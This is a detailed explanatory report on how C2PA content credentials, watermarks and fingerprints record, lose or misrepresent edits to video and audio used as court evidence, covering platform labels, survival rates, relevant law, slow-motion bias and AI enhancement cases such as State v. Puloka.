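| Instagram (Meta) | Photorealistic video or realistic audio that someone generated or altered digitally | Meta's AI tools and "industry-standard" AI signals | 14 of 17 |
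| X | No explicit requirement | Not specified | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | Unconfirmed | C2PA data | 67% in Indicator's audit |

Labelling seems to have improved. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on 169 of them, or 33%. When it repeated the audit in March 2026, YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The September result for Instagram is much better, but it is based on only 17 files from a different mix of AI tools.

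Even a perfect AI label would be a poor substitute for the edit list. A court might learn from it that AI played some part in the interview, but not that the AI phrase is at 285 seconds or that an editor removed 15 seconds of an answer. An ordinary cut would not normally trigger an AI label. Some platforms also have trouble reading data far simpler than a list of cuts. IPTC found that Pinterest recognised the AI code in OpenAI's manifests but missed it in Google's, which use a more complex form.

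YouTube also has a label for camera recordings. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes a "Captured with a camera" notice, based on C2PA data, in the expanded description of some videos. The notice is meant to confirm where a video came from and that its sound and picture have not been changed. The shortened interview should not qualify, but viewers could not tell from the missing notice that it had been cut, since most videos have none.

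Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A lawyer can ask a platform whether it still has the uploaded file or its manifest. A label alone does not prove that the platform kept either, because the platform may have read one code at upload and discarded the rest.

### Finding a lost manifest

C2PA's soft binding can reconnect a stripped copy with its manifest. It depends on the sound or picture, which stays recognisable after compression, and not on the exact bytes of the file. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes the combination of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints for images. For the interview, the process would be:

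1. The editing program embeds a watermark, a hidden identifier that changes the sound or picture too little for people to notice. Alternatively, it calculates a fingerprint, a compact description of the content, without changing anything.
2. It writes the identifier or fingerprint into a c2pa.soft-binding assertion, together with the name of the method, and signs the manifest.
3. It stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
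4. After a platform has stripped the manifest, an examiner's software reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint again.
5. The software sends the result to the repository, which returns the matching manifest and its edit list.

Someone has to embed a watermark before the video spreads, but an archive can calculate fingerprints for old recordings at any time. Both methods need a repository that still exists and gives the examiner access. It is unconfirmed whether Premiere or Sony's cameras add watermarks to video.

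The examiner also needs software for the right method. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 53 methods on C2PA's list in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only one of the fingerprints, ISCC, was an open standard for several types of media. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard recommends using a listed method but doesn't require it.

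### What a recovered edit list describes

The hash in a recovered manifest will usually not match the file in hand, because the platform or converter that dropped the manifest also created a new file with different bytes. C2PA does not allow a soft binding, such as a watermark, to replace the hard binding, so the watermark cannot fix the mismatch.

The examiner can still verify the manifest's signature, which confirms that nobody has changed the edit list since signing. But the list describes the 585-second file that the editing program signed, and the copy may have changed since then. Suppose someone downloads the interview, cuts another 20 seconds and uploads it again. The watermark in the remaining sound may still lead to the old manifest, which lists one cut and is marked as complete. The list was complete when the file was signed, but it omits the later edit that produced the 565-second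 copy.

Comparing lengths would reveal the missing 20 seconds, but not a phrase replaced with another of the same length. The examiner should therefore try to obtain the signed 585-second file and compare its sound and picture with the copy's. A repository that stores only manifests cannot supply that file.

Times in a recovered list also need converting if the copy is an excerpt. If a 30-second clip begins at second 270 of the signed version, the AI phrase moves from 285–289 to 15–19:

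clip time = signed time − 270

To use this formula, the examiner has to know where the excerpt begins. Some fingerprint systems can estimate the starting point, and Kazempourradi and colleagues included this in their tests.

The watermark may also lead the examiner to the wrong manifest. If the phone embedded a watermark during recording and the editing program left it in place, the examiner would retrieve the phone's manifest, which contains no edits. An empty edit list from a repository is therefore no evidence that the copy is unedited. The editing program could add a new watermark, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that detection errors increase when people watermark the same media repeatedly.

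### How well watermarks survive

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define the durability of a signal as the probability that software can still read it after the changes that are typical of a particular route:

D = Pr[V(T(x)) = 1, given V(x) = 1]

A signal's survival rate is the probability that it is still readable after a file goes through a given route, such as export, conversion or upload. In The Washington Post's test, the manifest survived on none of eight platforms, so its estimated survival rate for upload is zero. Watermarks survive more often, but their durability varies greatly by route.

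Recent tests in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, *CRAW* and *StreamMark* compare the open-source watermark AudioSeal with new watermarks that the researchers developed themselves. The first paper covers ordinary compression and neural codecs, which use AI to compress sound and then reconstruct it.

*CRAW* (2026) covers cropping, *StreamMark* (2026) covers cropping and compression, and *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) covers neural-codec resynthesis.

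| Change to the sound | AudioSeal's result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 32 or AAC at 64 kilobits per second | 100% of marked clips detected | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* |
| The neural codec DAC, at three settings | 55%, 77% and 91% detected | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* |
| The neural codec TiCodec | 0% detected | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* |
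| Cropping the start | F1 score of 0.101 | *CRAW* |
| Cropping the middle or end | F1 score of 0.995 | *CRAW* |
| Removing 70% of the audio | Accuracy of 1.00 | *StreamMark* |
| MP3 at a very low bitrate | Accuracy of 0.85 | *StreamMark* |
| Opus, a codec common in online calls | Accuracy of 0.57 | *StreamMark* |

An F1 score combines missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 1. The rows use different measures, so they do not form a ranking. The two cropping tests appear to conflict, but they used different procedures, and the position of the cut clearly matters. Cropping the start almost defeated AudioSeal in one test, and trimming a few seconds of silence from the start of an interview is a very common edit. The newer watermarks did much better in tests by their own developers. CRAW scored 0.992 after the same crop, and StreamMark had an accuracy above 99.89% with Opus.

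There is less evidence for video. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared several video watermarks on only six 2.5-second clips, though they also tested one of them, Video Seal, on a larger set of five-second clips. Video Seal embeds 256 bits, and software could rarely recover all of them after compression. Checking a video for a particular identifier is easier, because only about 65% of the bits need to agree to keep the calculated risk of a chance match below one in a million. The watermark is therefore more useful to an examiner who already has a candidate manifest than to one searching for an unknown manifest.

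The researchers also simulated re-recording audio and recording a screen. Across the full range of changes, fingerprints identified more of the audio copies, while watermarks confirmed more of the video copies. These overall results do not give a survival rate for re-recording alone. If someone filmed the interview from a monitor, an examiner should test the watermark under similar conditions before concluding anything from its absence.

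### False matches

A false match would attach another recording's edit list to the interview. For a watermark with n bits, the probability that random bits agree with a given identifier in at least k places is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. AudioSeal has only 16 bits, so even a perfect match has a probability of 1 in 65,536. That is small for a single comparison, but if the software mistakenly detects a watermark and searches a repository of 10,000 different identifiers, the chance of finding a match is about 15%. A repository with more than 65,536 recordings cannot even give each one its own identifier.

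The detector provides some protection because it first has to report a watermark. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, it did not falsely report one in any of the 46 unmarked audio clips. With so few clips, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 independent clips without an error. In their image tests, detectors for the TrustMark watermark falsely reported it in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures.

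The risk of a false fingerprint match grows with the size of the repository. If each comparison has a false-match probability p and the repository has N recordings, the expected number of false matches per search is N × p. If p is one in ten million, a repository of 100,000 recordings produces an average of one false match per 100 searches, and one of ten million produces an average of one per search. An expert should compare the content by ear and eye before telling a court that a recovered manifest belongs to the interview.

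In one study, some watermark bits changed between x86 and ARM processors because of differences in colour conversion. Two experts could therefore read slightly different identifiers from the same video, so each should report the hardware and software used.

### Microsoft's case for combining the methods

The Microsoft report by Young and colleagues examines what a checker can conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. It covers 60 combinations of results, such as a missing manifest with a readable watermark. Only 20 of them give high confidence, and they all come down to two situations:

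- The file has a valid manifest, and the hash matches.
- The file has a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

The second situation will be rare for uploaded videos, because re-encoding changes the hash. Even deleting the manifest from an MP4 can change the hash, because software then has to correct the file's index, which the hash normally covers.

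The uploaded interview would therefore fall into the low-confidence group even if its watermark survived perfectly. Young and colleagues also warn that a small change can alter a recording's meaning without altering its fingerprint. They recommend making low-confidence results available to forensic investigators but not showing them to the public. This makes sense for court cases, where an expert can use a recovered list to decide which seconds to examine and which original to request.

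The report analyzes possible results but does not measure how often they occur. Its high-confidence cases assume that a secure online service generated and signed the media, so they would not cover a phone recording made offline. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and one of the report's writers, Andrew Jenks, is the coalition's executive chair, according to The Washington Post. Despite these ties, the report predicts that sophisticated attackers will be able to defeat all three methods.

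Their most useful recommendation for a court is that platforms preserve details of where edits occurred and let users download the complete manifest. They also suggest that platforms explore adding a manifest when transforming an upload. For the interview, a platform could list the uploaded file as the parent, record c2pa.transcoded and sign the new version. The edit list would then survive with a valid link to the copy.

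### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed.

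The company behind the voice generator would therefore have to mark the AI phrase in the interview. Article 50 does not require a list of the other edits. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 do not count standard edits such as cropping, colour adjustment and compression as AI generation or manipulation.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not require platforms to preserve the mark. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it names prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure. The Commission's election guidelines recommend keeping those labels when users reshare content. Neither creates a general duty to keep a signed edit list.

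California's AI Transparency Act, which the state amended through a bill called AB 853, goes further. Young and colleagues set out the timetable as it stood in January 2026:

| Start | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated or altered content and offer a free choice to add a visible one |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, retain it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
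| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders produced for sale in California from that date | Give users the option to include provenance data |

On this timetable, the Act does not require platforms to keep the interview's record in December 2026, but it does from January 2027. The retention rule covers "system provenance data" and digital signatures, though it is less clear whether it covers every entry in an edit list. The platform's notice to users must cover AI generation, substantial AI alteration and capture by a device, so it could leave out an ordinary 15-second cut even if the platform keeps the manifest.

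Young and colleagues criticise the Act's requirement that AI disclosures be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. People can easily remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. Young and colleagues also fear that platforms will display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records.

The duties in the table and in Article 50 do not require the developer of an ordinary editing program to make it record cuts, so a platform could keep a manifest intact and still have no record of the missing 15 seconds.

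## Whether the record separates harmless edits from edits that change meaning

Even if the editing program listed every change to the detective's interview and the list survived every upload, the court would still have to decide which changes altered what the witness appears to say. C2PA helps somewhat by classifying some actions as editorial and others as non-editorial. This distinction works for changes of file format but poorly for cuts, filters and AI, because an editor can use the same tool to remove a cough or a confession, and programs usually name an action after the tool used.

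### Where C2PA draws the line

Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard defines an editorial transformation as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content. A non-editorial transformation, such as re-encoding or scaling, produces an "asset rendition", another version of the same content. A smaller copy of the interview for a phone would be a rendition.

C2PA applies these terms to only four of its 26 general actions:

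| Classification in the action's definition | Actions |
|---|---|
| Editorial | c2pa.edited |
| Non-editorial | c2pa.enhanced, c2pa.transcoded, c2pa.repackaged |
| None | The other 22, including c2pa.trimmed, c2pa.deleted, c2pa.changedSpeed and c2pa.dubbed |

Replacing a witness's voice can change the meaning of an interview, but neither c2pa.dubbed nor c2pa.trimmed has a classification. Software that warned viewers only about actions defined as editorial would therefore flag c2pa.edited but not a cut recorded as c2pa.trimmed.

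C2PA also has a rule for whole lists of actions. If a list contains only c2pa.published, c2pa.transcoded and c2pa.repackaged after the opening entry, the signer is asserting that there was no editorial change. This is the closest the standard comes to a guarantee that the meaning is the same. A broadcaster could use such a list to show that it had compressed an interview for its website without changing the words.

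Before relying on that promise, a lawyer should check that the signer marked the list as complete and included it as a created assertion, not a gathered one.

As a sensible precaution, the rule leaves out c2pa.enhanced, even though C2PA defines that action as non-editorial. The promise therefore doesn't cover an interview edited with noise reduction.

Even a true rendition can lose evidence. The definition of c2pa.transcoded covers reductions in resolution and bitrate without limiting either. Heavy compression could make a number plate unreadable or blur the end of "can't" until it sounds like "can", and the entry would still be classed as non-editorial.

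### A two-second cut

Suppose the witness says, "I saw him with the knife. No, that was his brother." An editor removes the correction, which runs from second 249 to second 251, and the witness now appears to accuse the wrong man. A program that records edits in detail would record c2pa.trimmed with a range of 249 to 251.

If the witness had coughed during those two seconds instead, the program would have written the same entry. The length of a cut doesn't show whether it changes the meaning either. This one removes a third of one per cent of the 600-second interview, while a 90-second cut might remove only a coffee break.

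Cutting silence can also change meaning. A witness who waits two seconds before answering "yes" may sound unsure, and cutting the pause removes that sign of doubt. An ordinary transcript would probably omit the pause too.

The program could have written c2pa.edited with no range. C2PA defines that action as an editorial change, so a reader would get a clearer warning but wouldn't know where to look. The c2pa.trimmed entry lacks that warning but is much more useful, because a lawyer can use it to request two particular seconds of the original.

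### Noise reduction and a background voice

C2PA's three examples of c2pa.enhanced are noise reduction, sharpening, and multi-band compression, which adjusts the loudness of high and low sounds separately. C2PA describes these changes as "non-editorial", which is fair when the noise being removed is a steady hum.

Now suppose a second officer whispers "say it was him" just before the witness answers. The whisper could be the most important sound in the recording, and a noise filter might remove it. Spectral subtraction, one of the simpler methods, shows how:

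1. The program measures the strength of the noise at each frequency, N, in a passage where nobody is speaking.
2. It divides the recording into very short slices and measures the strength of the sound at each frequency, X.
3. It subtracts a multiple of the noise, so that the new strength is Y = max(X − αN, 0).
4. It rebuilds the sound from the new values.

The editor chooses α, the strength of the filter. Suppose that at one frequency the noise alone has a strength of 10. The witness's voice raises the total to 60, but the whisper raises it only to 14.

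| α | Witness after filtering | Whisper after filtering | Noise after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an editor uses a filter to remove noise from a recording that contains a witness's voice and a whisper. A weaker and a stronger setting both remove the noise and leave the witness easy to hear, but the stronger one also erases the whisper. The content credentials could contain the same entry for both edits, since the standard has no field for filter strength.

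AI tools add another risk because a tool trained to keep only the main speaker may remove a second voice, however loud it is. In the white paper *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content*, C2PA mentions noise reduction and "stem separation cleanup" together as AI changes that may affect only part of a recording. Stem separation splits a mixture into its sources, such as one voice and everything else. It is useful for music, but in a police interview it could remove a speaker from the recording.

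C2PA's terms can mislead a reader about which edits change meaning. Under its guidance, a slight reduction in the volume of a passage may be recorded as c2pa.edited, which is classed as editorial, while a filter that erases a whisper would be recorded as c2pa.enhanced, which is classed as non-editorial.

### A slowed replay

If someone saves part of a video at half speed, the matching action is c2pa.changedSpeed. Psychologists have found that slow motion can change how viewers judge a person's intent, so this edit may be less safe than it looks, even if all the frames and words are still there.

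*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments, with 1,610 participants, showing that slow motion can make the same action seem more intentional. The videos were surveillance footage of a real murder and television replays of violent contact in professional football. For the murder footage, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before firing. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* gives the ratings as 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion.

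The researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have unanimously favored conviction at the start of deliberations after seeing the video at regular speed, compared with 150 after seeing it in slow motion.

That fourfold increase comes from a much smaller difference between individuals. If each juror votes to convict with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a unanimous jury is p¹². The results then correspond to:

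- p ≈ 0.763 at regular speed, because 0.763¹² is about 0.039
- p ≈ 0.854 in slow motion, because 0.854¹² is about 0.150.

So roughly nine more people in every hundred would vote to convict, which is still a worrying effect for a playback setting. But the simulation covers only first votes, and real jurors would hear other evidence and argue with each other before reaching a verdict.

#### Telling viewers about the speed

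A content credential could tell viewers that someone had slowed the video. Caruso and his colleagues gave participants similar information by telling them how much time had really passed. According to Chicago Booth Review, this weakened the effect but did not remove it.

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) tested something even closer to a displayed edit record. Participants watched four basketball fouls, lasting 2.6 to 8 seconds, at normal, half and quarter speed. Only one of the two groups saw the speed in the corner of each video. After watching each clip twice, participants rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the foul was.

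The planned analysis covered 40 people, and a further analysis covered all 102 participants. In both, fouls seemed more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, but half speed made no significant difference. In the larger sample, people who saw a label showing the speed rated fouls as less intentional overall, but their ratings rose with slow motion about as much as everyone else's. The label may have made people generally more cautious without helping them correct for the speed.

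The study is small, and all four fouls came from one match, so a modest benefit from the label could easily have gone undetected. Hüttner and colleagues also point out that no objective measure exists of how intentional a foul was, so nobody can say whether the ratings at normal speed were more accurate. Slow motion did have the clear advantage of making participants more likely to recognise the foul.

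Studies of referees disagree about how slow motion affects judgments of intent and punishment. Spitz and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion led referees to choose more severe punishments, especially for high-impact tackles. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, asked 80 elite English officials to judge 60 incidents and found no significant overall difference in intent scores between slow motion and real time. They suggest that slow motion may even help officials distinguish moderate offences from severe ones.

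Mather and Breivik limit their conclusion to elite officials, who judge such incidents for a living. Jurors are more like the ordinary viewers in the other experiments. It seems reasonable for a court to allow slow motion when it reveals a detail, such as which hand held the knife, but also to show the passage at normal speed before asking jurors about intent.

For that, the court needs to know how much someone slowed the video. Version 2.2 has no standard parameter for the speed factor. A reader can calculate it if the record gives the passage's position in both files:

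speed factor = length in the original ÷ length in the output

If seconds 60 to 70 of the original became seconds 60 to 80 of the output, that section plays at half speed (10 ÷ 20). A reader who has only one of those ranges would need the original or a written description to work out the speed.

### AI enhancement that adds detail

In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, the court rejected an enhanced video even though it knew which software had been used and had the original for comparison. The case is a useful test of C2PA's approach because many content credentials would give a court less information.

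Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the unaltered video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show a clearer version. The defence's expert said the original had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges. He had processed it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

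The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, said the AI tool had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original contained and had used a method no forensic video expert had reviewed. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reports that he called the result a fake video. This is strong language from an opposing witness, and extra pixels do not prove that the picture is false.

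How the software fills in those pixels matters more. Suppose a program makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, so each original pixel has to fill 16 places. A method called nearest neighbour copies the original pixel into all 16. The picture looks blocky, but it has no detail that the camera did not record. An AI model instead estimates the new pixels based on the pictures in its training data, so it might turn a dark smudge in someone's hand into a sharp-edged gun.

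Fredericks relied on guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes recommendations for forensic examiners. According to Case Briefs Co's summary, *State v. Puloka*, that guidance favours nearest neighbour for preserving detail in small objects. None of the defence expert, other forensic video analysts or the court could evaluate what Topaz had produced, according to the same summary.

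Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024, and both sides had to use the original. The court's test depends on whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. Film-makers widely use Topaz, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge considered forensic video analysts the relevant experts, and they had not accepted it. Gizmodo quotes his concern that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software.

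A content credential could have recorded the tool's name and version, which ten seconds it changed, and the hash of the original. None of this would have answered the judge's main objection, because he still would not have known which visible details came from the camera.

The action's name might have made the problem worse. C2PA's white paper uses c2pa.enhanced in an example of an existing file that someone modified with generative AI. If a program followed this example for the Puloka video, the AI enlargement would have a non-editorial name, c2pa.enhanced. A nearest-neighbour enlargement would also have a non-editorial name, c2pa.transcoded, which covers resolution scaling.

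The source type gives a better warning, because compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia would show that generative AI had changed the video. A lawyer who sees c2pa.enhanced should therefore check the source type before accepting the change as technical. But the source type would be the same whether the AI had slightly smoothed a wall or added a gun that wasn't there.

### AI enhancement that supplies words

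The same problem can arise in sound. An ordinary noise filter mostly turns parts of the existing sound up or down. A generative speech tool can use what it learned from the speech in its training data to produce new sound that is likely to match the noisy recording. If a door slams as a witness says "I can't identify him", the tool may have to fill in the end of "can't" and could produce a clear "can" instead.

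If a slammed door covers a word, listeners to the original recording would hear that the word is unclear. After an enhancement tool fills it in, they might hear a clear statement and have no reason to suspect that part of it was covered. This is dangerous even when the tool chooses the right word, because the court cannot tell that the tool chose it.

Researchers often measure changes of this kind with the word error rate:

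WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words spoken, S is the number changed into other words, D is the number missing and I is the number added. If "can't" becomes "can" in a 200-word answer, the error rate is only 0.5%. Dropping an "um" could give the same rate. An average score therefore cannot show that a tool is safe to use for evidence.

An examiner could run a more relevant test with recordings whose words are known. The examiner would add noise like that in the interview, process the result with the same tool and settings, and count errors in negatives, names and numbers separately. This would give an idea of the risk of such errors, but would not reveal what the witness said while the door slammed.

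A precise time range has limited value here. If the editor enhanced the whole track, the correct range is the whole interview, even if only one altered syllable changes the meaning. The program can record where it applied the tool, but has no simple way to detect where the tool made an error.

### Changes during playback

A change to how a video appears on screen may not be recorded in its content credentials. At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to zoom in on a video on an iPad. The defence argued that Apple's zoom function used AI that could manipulate the picture. According to National Law Review's *Synthetic Media Creates New Authenticity Concerns for Legal Evidence* (2025), the court wanted an expert to testify that zooming would not alter the underlying video, and the prosecution could not provide one at short notice.

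In this dispute, a content credential could have helped show only that the file was unchanged. Zooming in a player does not normally change the file, so its hash would still match and the manifest would remain valid. But the jury sees an enlarged picture for which the player has to calculate extra pixels, and the file's credential does not record that calculation. An expert would have to explain the player's method or enlarge the picture with a known method.

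Slow motion raises the same issue. If a lawyer opens the video in an ordinary player and selects half speed, there is no c2pa.changedSpeed entry, because nobody has saved a new file. A jury convicted John Lewis of killing a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop. On appeal, his attorney argued that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional, but the court rejected the argument, Chicago Booth Review reports. Only the court's own record, not a credential on the original video, could show how often the jurors saw the video slowed down and by how much.

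### Why C2PA leaves the judgment to readers

C2PA has a good reason for not trying to label every edit as harmless or harmful. The effect of an edit can depend on a dispute that begins years later, which editing software cannot predict. For example, an editor might cut a witness's remark that it had just stopped raining. The cut seems trivial at the time, but it matters if the defendant later says he was sheltering from the rain somewhere else.

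The C2PA standard does not label provenance data "good" or "bad", which fits this approach. It describes assertions as signals that people can use to form their own view of a file. That can work very well for the cut at second 249, because the reader needs only the cut's position and access to the original to judge it.

Neutral labels also protect honest editors. If software marked every cut as a change of meaning, a newsroom's file with a cough removed would carry the same warning as one with a denial removed. Viewers would probably soon ignore the warning.

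But this defence depends on details that the standard makes optional, such as the position of a cut. The names are also less neutral than the principle suggests, since calling an edit "non-editorial" states that the meaning is unchanged. A program can reliably report that it reduced noise, but it usually cannot determine whether the noise included a voice that mattered. C2PA could avoid the problem by describing enhancement only as a technical operation, without stating whether it changed the meaning.

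### What forensic examiners record

Forensic examiners also enhance recordings, and courts do not treat every filter as tampering. Forensic enhancement differs from ordinary editing mainly in what examiners preserve and document. SWGDE and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) expect examiners to preserve the original, work on a copy, and document the steps and settings so that another qualified person can repeat the work.

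A content credential could hold much of the same information, but it has different minimum requirements:

| Forensic practice | What a valid credential must contain |
|---|---|
| Keep the original unchanged | A link to the source ingredient; the file itself can be elsewhere or lost |
| Name the software and version for each step | No software name for each action |
| Record the settings | No settings |
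| Record the order of the steps | The opening action first, with no guaranteed order after that |
| Allow another examiner to repeat the work | No such requirement |

The order of edits can change the result even when the settings are the same. In the earlier example, the whisper had a strength of 14 and the noise 10. If the editor first subtracts the noise with α = 1 and then triples the volume, the whisper ends at 12. If the editor triples the volume first but the program still subtracts the old noise value of 10, the whisper ends at 32, along with a good deal of noise. An examiner with an unordered list of edits could not tell which order to reproduce.

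Repeating an AI enhancement does not show whether the details it added are real. An examiner who uses the same model, settings and random seed might produce exactly the same picture of a gun. That would show that the expert described the process honestly, but the model could add the same false gun every time. The examiner also needs independent tests of how often the method adds false details to similar recordings.

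### What a useful entry would contain

The standard allows programs to add their own parameters, so a developer could record much more about the three ordinary edits without waiting for a new version. In the shortened example below, the names beginning with "com.example" are invented, and all times refer to the original recording.

```
{
  "action": "c2pa.trimmed",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "4.1" },
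  "description": "Removed: No, that was his brother.",
  "changes": [ { "region": [
    { "type": "temporal",
      "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "249", "end": "251" } }
  ] } ],
  "parameters": {
    "com.example.step": 1,
    "com.example.removedAudio": ".../c2pa.embedded-data"
  }
},
{
  "action": "c2pa.enhanced",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "4.1" },
  "description": "Noise reduction on the whole audio track.",
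  "parameters": {
    "com.example.step": 2,
    "com.example.method": "spectral subtraction",
    "com.example.strength": 1.5,
    "com.example.noiseSample": "12.0-13.5"
  }
},
{
  "action": "c2pa.changedSpeed",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "4.1" },
  "changes": [ { "region": [
    { "type": "temporal",
      "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "60", "end": "70" } }
  ] } ],
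  "parameters": {
    "com.example.step": 3,
    "com.example.speed": 0.5
  }
}
```

The most useful addition to the record of the cut is the removed sound. C2PA's embedded data assertion can hold a file in any format, and two seconds of audio at 64 kilobits per second take up about 16,000 bytes. A lawyer could then play the missing words instead of relying on the editor's description. If the words named a protected witness, the program should leave the audio out and the police should keep it under seal.

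If the record included the noise reduction method, its strength and the noise sample, an examiner could repeat the filter on the original. The program could also save the difference between the sound before and after filtering. If listeners heard speech in that difference, they would know the filter had removed more than hiss. At the same bitrate, the difference for the whole 600-second interview would be about 4.8 million bytes, so a program might store it separately and put only its hash in the manifest.

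The record of an AI enhancement needs to include the model's exact version, its settings, any random seed and the unprocessed passage. Marking the places where the model's output was least certain would also help, if the tool can measure that. A court could then play the unprocessed passage with the slammed door and decide whether anyone can hear "can" or "can't" under the noise.

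## How a valid record can be incomplete or false

Positions, filter settings and a copy of the removed sound make a list of edits far more useful to a court, but only if the list is accurate, and no validator can test that. Jia and colleagues point out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Some of the most likely causes of a misleading list involve no bad faith.

### Edits that a program does not log

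An editing program can work out which actions to list by keeping a history of commands while the user works, or by reading the finished project at export and describing what it contains.

A command history may list edits that are not in the finished file. If the editor bleeps a name in the detective's interview and then undoes the change, a badly designed program could still record the bleep. The defence would then look for a hidden name in an unaltered passage.

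A program that lists edits by reading the finished project may miss some of them. Editors often save a passage with its effects already applied and import the result as a new clip, so that the computer does not have to recalculate the effects. At the final export, the program finds a clip with no effects and does not list the noise filter that removed the second officer's whisper.

Plug-ins from other companies cause a similar problem. A noise gate, for example, silences everything below a chosen volume. The editing software sends audio to the plug-in and receives audio back, so it can log the plug-in's name but may not detect that a quiet remark between two answers has been removed. If the software's developer also set it to mark every list of edits as complete, the record will contain an unintentionally false statement.

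The claim of origin is still true, since the interview did come from the detective's phone. However, the edit list does not accurately record the edits, which is its only purpose.

### Gaps between programs

Epstein warns investigators in *C2PA and media authentication* that credentials are effective only if a device or program creates them at the start and every later tool and platform preserves them. If a recording passes through five programs, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping and extending the record, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

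What a reader can notice depends on where the chain breaks:

| Position of the gap | What the court's file contains | What is missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first signature | An edit list that starts when the editing program opened the file | Everything between recording and import |
| Between two programs that sign | A valid list from the second program, often without the phone's manifest | The edits made in between |
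| After the last signature | No manifest, or one that does not match the file | The latest edits, and often the whole list |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "silent when absent". A gap in the middle of a chain is harder to notice than a missing manifest because the manifests around it may all be valid.

One such gap could easily arise when a police editor extracts the sound from an interview filmed on a phone, cleans it in an audio program that writes no credentials, and puts the cleaned WAV file under the original picture in Premiere. Premiere carries over the credentials of source files, so the export can include the phone's manifest. A reader might assume that this manifest also covers the sound, although the phone's soundtrack is no longer in the file. If Premiere lists the WAV file as a separate ingredient with no manifest, that entry may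 be the only clue that the sound has a different history. An examiner should therefore trace the sound and the picture separately.

### Wrong descriptions and contradictory watermarks

A developer might record every audio effect as c2pa.enhanced, even one that replaces words. A dishonest signer could use the same action name to hide a synthetic phrase. The two entries would look identical, and both signatures would be valid.

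How easily someone can falsify a record depends on who chooses the action names. Ordinary editing software normally chooses them itself, so a user who wants a false entry has to find a way around the software. An organisation that runs its own signing tool can write any list of actions it likes. A court should therefore ask whether the program detected an edit itself or a person supplied the description.

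In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed how small the false part of a record can be. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an AI image generator, and added a watermark that marked them as AI-generated. They then signed copies with two manifests. The accurate one contained the action c2pa.created and the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia. The misleading one contained c2pa.edited, named a generic photo editor and left out the source type.

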